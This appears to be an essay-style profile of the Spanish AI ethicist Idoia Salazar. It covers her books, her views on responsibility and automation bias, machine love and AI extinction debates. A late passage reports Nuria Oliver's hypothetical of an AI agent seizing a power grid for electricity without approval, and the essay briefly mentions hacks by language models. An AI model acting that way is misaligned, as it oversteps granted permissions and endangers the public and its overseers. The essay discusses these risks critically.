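Salazar set out her views at greatest length in two books she wrote with Richard Benjamins, who helped her found OdiseIA, so the claims in them are his as well. *El mito del algoritmo* (The Myth of the Algorithm) came out in 2020. Its subtitle, *cuentos y cuentas de la Inteligencia Artificial*, plays on the Spanish words for stories and sums. In later years she returned to this contrast between what people imagine about AI and what it calculates. Anaya Multimedia published *El algoritmo y yo* (The Algorithm and I), a guide to everyday life with AI, in 2021.

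### A week with algorithms

*El algoritmo y yo* is organized as a week, with each day covering an area of life, such as health on Tuesday and education on Wednesday. Each chapter ends with a short list of advice. The book also has texts by 38 guests, who give their own views. They include the philosophers Victoria Camps and Daniel Innerarity and partners at PwC and Deloitte.

Much of the advice starts from how a system works. Salazar and Benjamins describe three ways a film service picks its suggestions. Some suggestions resemble films the person has already watched, so watching several favourites early on improves them. Others depend on a profile, which the user can complete by hand or refine by rating suggestions. Collaborative filtering relies on the choices of other people who watched the same film, so the user can change very little. More data usually means better suggestions, but the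 data goes to the provider, who owns the algorithm. Salazar and Benjamins want people to decide what they are comfortable sharing. They accept that consent is harder for data that people generate by using a service than for a name or address.

They explain to medical professionals why two kinds of error need different weights. A false positive diagnoses an illness the patient doesn't have, and a false negative misses one the patient has. Developers usually try to keep both low, which the authors think is right only if both do equal harm. With COVID-19, a false positive kept a healthy household at home, while a false negative left an infected person free to infect others. If one missed infection does as much harm as isolating ten healthy people, a test that wrongly isolates nine people for each extra infection it catches is still an improvement.

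### Who is responsible for following an algorithm?

The book ends with seven recommendations, one of which is to keep practising decisions. Salazar and Benjamins compare judgement to a muscle. They say people have weaker bodies since machines took over physical work, and no longer remember phone numbers. If people also let algorithms decide too often, they may become "very easy to dominate". Salazar and Benjamins predict "gyms of the mind" as a remedy. This argument by analogy would need evidence that judgement weakens without use, as muscles do.

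Another recommendation is that people who develop and introduce AI replace "I can" with "should I?" (*puedo* and *debo* in Spanish). Suppose sad customers spend more, and a shop's software can tell from a customer's behaviour that she is sad. An engineer can find out whether the software works, but before switching it on, the company should decide separately whether it is right to take advantage of her mood.

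The most debatable recommendation is about responsibility. Salazar and Benjamins write that an algorithm's recommendation is only an option, and that a person with sound criteria decides whether to follow it. They conclude that final responsibility will "ALWAYS" be that person's and not the algorithm's, "at least for now".

That is reasonable as a statement about algorithms, because a program can't pay compensation or answer to a court. It is less convincing as a guide to how people behave. Psychologists call the tendency to trust an automated aid over other evidence "automation bias". In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People with the aid did worse at monitoring than people without it. They missed events when the aid failed to alert them,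 and they followed wrong advice that contradicted their training and the accurate instruments in front of them.

The book's back cover does describe the problem, saying that people often follow AI systems' decisions without being aware of it. Salazar and Benjamins recommend awareness and training, which probably help. But the people in the experiment had training too, and telling people they are responsible doesn't give them the time or knowledge to check the system's decisions.

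Salazar and Benjamins place companies on a scale from AI for social good, typically the work of charities, to deliberate misuse by criminal organisations. Most companies fall somewhere in between. When a company discovers that its product spreads false news or causes addiction, it can choose how to respond. Salazar and Benjamins ask what social media and online advertising companies should do when such an effect limits people's freedom, and they write that no company has answered explicitly. They also note the growing number of voluntary ethical codes and the then forthcoming EU regulation.

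This divides responsibility more fairly than the word "always" does. A patient can ask a doctor why a system reached its conclusion, as the book advises, although the doctor may not be able to explain it. But the patient can't know whether developers trained the system mostly on white patients' records. In the authors' example, a system trained that way could learn to overlook black people who need psychological treatment. Only the developer or the hospital can check for that.

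Many people never receive a recommendation they could reject. A job applicant, for example, may see only the refusal. The book reprints part of the Spanish government's non-binding Charter of Digital Rights, which covers some of these cases. Under the charter, organisations that make automated decisions about people should tell them the purpose and how to object.

### Culture, law and company risk

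Salazar's research group at CEU San Pablo focuses on a multicultural approach to AI ethics, according to MIT Sloan Management Review. *El algoritmo y yo* has a section on how culture, place and time affect decisions, with a guest text by Emmanuel Goffi of the Global AI Ethics Institute. The general argument for this approach is that people in different societies can reasonably disagree about the same system. Another guest, the physicist José Ignacio Latorre, expected kind artificial voices to look after older people and make them less lonely. Some families would welcome that and others would see it as neglect, partly because of what their society expects of adult children.

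The main objection to a multicultural approach is that a government or company can defend almost anything, including surveillance, as local custom. The approach therefore needs some limits that apply everywhere. Salazar seems to accept this, since she had already called for an international ethical code in her 2018 article on robots and journalism.

She also supports legislation. In a 2023 essay in *Inteligencia artificial*, an issue of the Spanish magazine Bifurcaciones, she wrote that there was broad agreement on the need for new laws, a specific ethics and rules for living with AI. She thought these were needed whether or not machines ever had feelings, and however autonomous they became. The essay doesn't mention the EU AI Act, which was still a draft. The clearest sign that she supports that law is her work on Spain's sandbox.

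In the same issue, Justo Hidalgo, AI director of the Spanish digital industry association Adigital, discussed the arguments about the draft in more detail. He argued that regulation could guide innovation and that companies often do their most lasting work within limits. He also described the worry that strict rules for high-risk systems and large models would put Europe at a disadvantage. He was unsure which systems the draft counted as high-risk and what small companies would have to do. He was right to worry about the definition, which later caused problems for some applicants to the Spanish sandbox.

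In her answer to an MIT Sloan Management Review panel question, Salazar disagreed that organisations were expanding their risk management enough to deal with AI. She accepted that some leading technology companies and highly regulated sectors had begun, but thought most organisations were at an early stage and that AI was spreading faster than they could adapt. She blamed a lack of widely accepted standards for assessing AI risk, a shortage of people who understood both AI and risk management, and a tendency to underestimate how complex the risks were. The answer is undated, but her biography there describes her work on Spain's AI certification as current, so it probably dates from between 2023 and 2025.

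She gave no figures, so this is an expert's impression and weaker evidence than an independent survey would be. AESIA's guides support her point about standards, since they were a stopgap for the same lack of standards. A shortage of experts is also a reason not to rely on the individual user. If companies can't find people able to assess a system, their customers are unlikely to manage it alone.

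### Can a machine love?

Salazar's 2023 essay "¿Podría ser un robot capaz de amar?" (Could a robot be capable of love?) begins with films, which she thinks have made relationships between people and machines familiar and created prejudices about them. In Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001), a company builds a robot boy who can love. She picks out the film's question of what a person would owe a robot that truly loved them. In *Her* (2013), a lonely writer falls in love with a program that has no body.

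She then describes two real cases. Akihiko Kondo, a Japanese man, spent more than €17,000 on a wedding to Hatsune Miku, a virtual singer who appears as a hologram in a glass case. The marriage had no legal force, but the company that owns Miku issued a certificate. Sophia, a robot made by Hanson Robotics, can show more than 60 emotional expressions while talking to an interviewer.

Salazar said that AI had no feelings or emotions "today", although people could increasingly simulate them, and that it was hard to predict whether it ever would. She noted that many of the researchers working on the question began from philosophical ideas about what makes someone human and from the chemistry of emotion.

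By 4 December 2026 she was more direct. Baena published her interview with the news agency EFE as *Idoia Salazar, directora del Observatorio de la IA* (2026), under the headline "No AI loves you; it only calculates you". According to its summary, AI models can simulate empathy and affection, but people should not mistake their responses for emotions.

The two statements agree about the present. The 2023 essay left the future open, and the 2026 headline is about AI now and doesn't rule out a change of mind. The main change is in emphasis. In 2023 Salazar used the example of an unusual wedding to ask what a machine might become, whereas in 2026 she was warning users about a mistake they could make in an ordinary conversation.

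"It only calculates" works better as a warning than as an argument that AI has no emotions. The argument holds only if calculation can never amount to emotion, and philosophers disagree about that. Some think feelings require a living body and its chemistry, while others think a system that worked in the right way could have them whatever it was made of. The warning holds either way, because a person who takes a chatbot's affection as proof of love may trust it with private information or follow its advice too readily, and the company behind it may profit from both.

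Other Spanish specialists made a related point that autumn. Scientists at a meeting covered by Arrilucea (2026), in *Ni piensa ni conspira*, warned that the way people talk about AI can affect how much responsibility companies accept. If people describe a program as if it had thought or plotted something, they may forget to ask who built and deployed it.

### Would humanity disappear without AI?

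Salazar argues that humanity will disappear if it does not take advantage of AI, because the world can't deal with global problems such as climate change and health crises without the best technology. Casado (2026) reported this argument in *Idoia Salazar (OdiseIA)*, an EFE interview of 20 September 2026, a month when the Spanish press was widely discussing whether AI could wipe out humanity.

AI can clearly help with such problems. *El algoritmo y yo* describes a study by the bank BBVA that estimated companies' carbon footprints from their payments for electricity, gas and fuel. But the claim in the headline is much stronger. It is true only if these crises threaten human survival and AI is necessary to overcome them. Climate change could do enormous damage without causing extinction, and vaccines and clean energy existed before today's AI. Salazar and Benjamins themselves wrote in 2021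 that AI has its own carbon footprint, and called for ways to measure and reduce it.

Someone could accept everything Salazar said about climate change and still fear that people will lose control of AI, because a technology can help against one threat and create another.

Cristian Canton, who leads AI research at Spain's national supercomputing centre and used to work at Meta, rejected the extinction warnings for a different reason. He told del Castillo (2026), in *Cristian Canton, ingeniero y exjefe de IA en Meta*, that AI was not going to kill everyone and that it was too early to claim it would. He thought the real risk was misuse by people with bad intentions.

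Three Spanish experts were more critical of the companies. In Agencia SINC's *Distracción, ‘marketing’ y cero responsabilidades* (undated), they called talk of superintelligence and extinction a smokescreen for problems AI was already causing. They wanted people to call recent hacks by language models "cybercrimes" and the law to hold developers directly liable. They may be the same three experts who spoke at a briefing covered on 22 September by SMC España's *Inteligencia artificial, sus ‘superpoderes’ y el relato apocalíptico* (2026). Another question raised at that briefing was whether economic interests lay behind calls to slow AI down.

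A company's motive for giving a warning doesn't make the warning false, so the smokescreen argument can't establish how large the risk is. The demand for liability is stronger because it holds whether the risk is large or small. A developer that has to pay for the damage its systems do has a reason to prevent both ordinary hacks and much worse accidents.

Nuria Oliver, who belongs to OdiseIA's network and directs the research foundation ELLIS Alicante, was more worried about what AI might do without anyone intending harm. In El Universal's *La IA se nos va de las manos* (2026), she imagined an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, taking over the power grid to get a great deal of electricity for its task. She said the result would be far worse than the blackout Spain had already had, and that hospitals and defence were also at risk because their cybersecurity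 was not ready for such sophisticated attacks. Alicia Ortiz de Zárate, a researcher at the Autonomous University of Madrid, added that the more autonomous an agent is, the harder it is to trace who is responsible for what it does.

Oliver's disaster example is hypothetical, and a power failure is far less serious than extinction. But it shows a gap in an argument Benjamins made in the 2023 *Bifurcaciones* issue. He wrote that AI had no intentions or consciousness and could not reason, so the harm depended on the people who used it. He accepted that nobody could rule out a disaster with scientific certainty, but he opposed stopping all development because of science fiction. The agent in Oliver's example does damage without a malicious user or any wish to hurt anyone, because it pursues an ordinary task by a means that nobody approved.

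Agents also weaken the advice Salazar and Benjamins gave in 2021, which they sensibly qualified with "at least for now". When a system recommends a film, the viewer still decides whether to watch it. But an agent that organises a trip can check a calendar, contact the airline and, if it has permission, pay for the flight. The user makes the main decision when granting that permission, before knowing exactly what the agent will do.

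### People first, then machines

Two weeks after the September interview, Salazar's organisation, OdiseIA, argued for "human–human alignment" at the launch of OdiseIA4Human. In AI research, alignment usually means getting a system to act on the goals and values its makers or users intend. OdiseIA wanted people to reach agreement among themselves first, and then build an alliance with AI based on ethics and human supervision. It wanted less "paralysing fear" and more shared responsibility.

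Salazar's own words were milder than the September headline. She said that people had been right to spend years talking about the risks of AI, and that society should now agree on the future it wants and work to make AI an ally.

Her argument highlights that a system may do exactly what its owner wants and still harm everyone else, which a purely technical account of alignment can miss. An employer might want software that hires the cheapest staff, while applicants want a fair hearing, and better engineering can't resolve that conflict. If the public doesn't settle such conflicts, the company that builds the system will do so by default.

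The order of the steps is the problem. People have never fully agreed on their values, and OdiseIA says that AI is already part of daily life and work, so waiting for agreement would leave current systems without limits. Agreement also wouldn't solve the engineering problem. Even if everyone agreed that an agent must not seize a power grid, developers would still have to make sure that it never did.

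Salazar's multicultural approach makes full agreement even less likely, because it starts from the differences between societies. Agreement and multiculturalism fit together better if people agree only on certain limits and on how to settle disputes. The AI Act is an agreement of this kind among 27 countries, which did not need to share one view of a good life to pass it.
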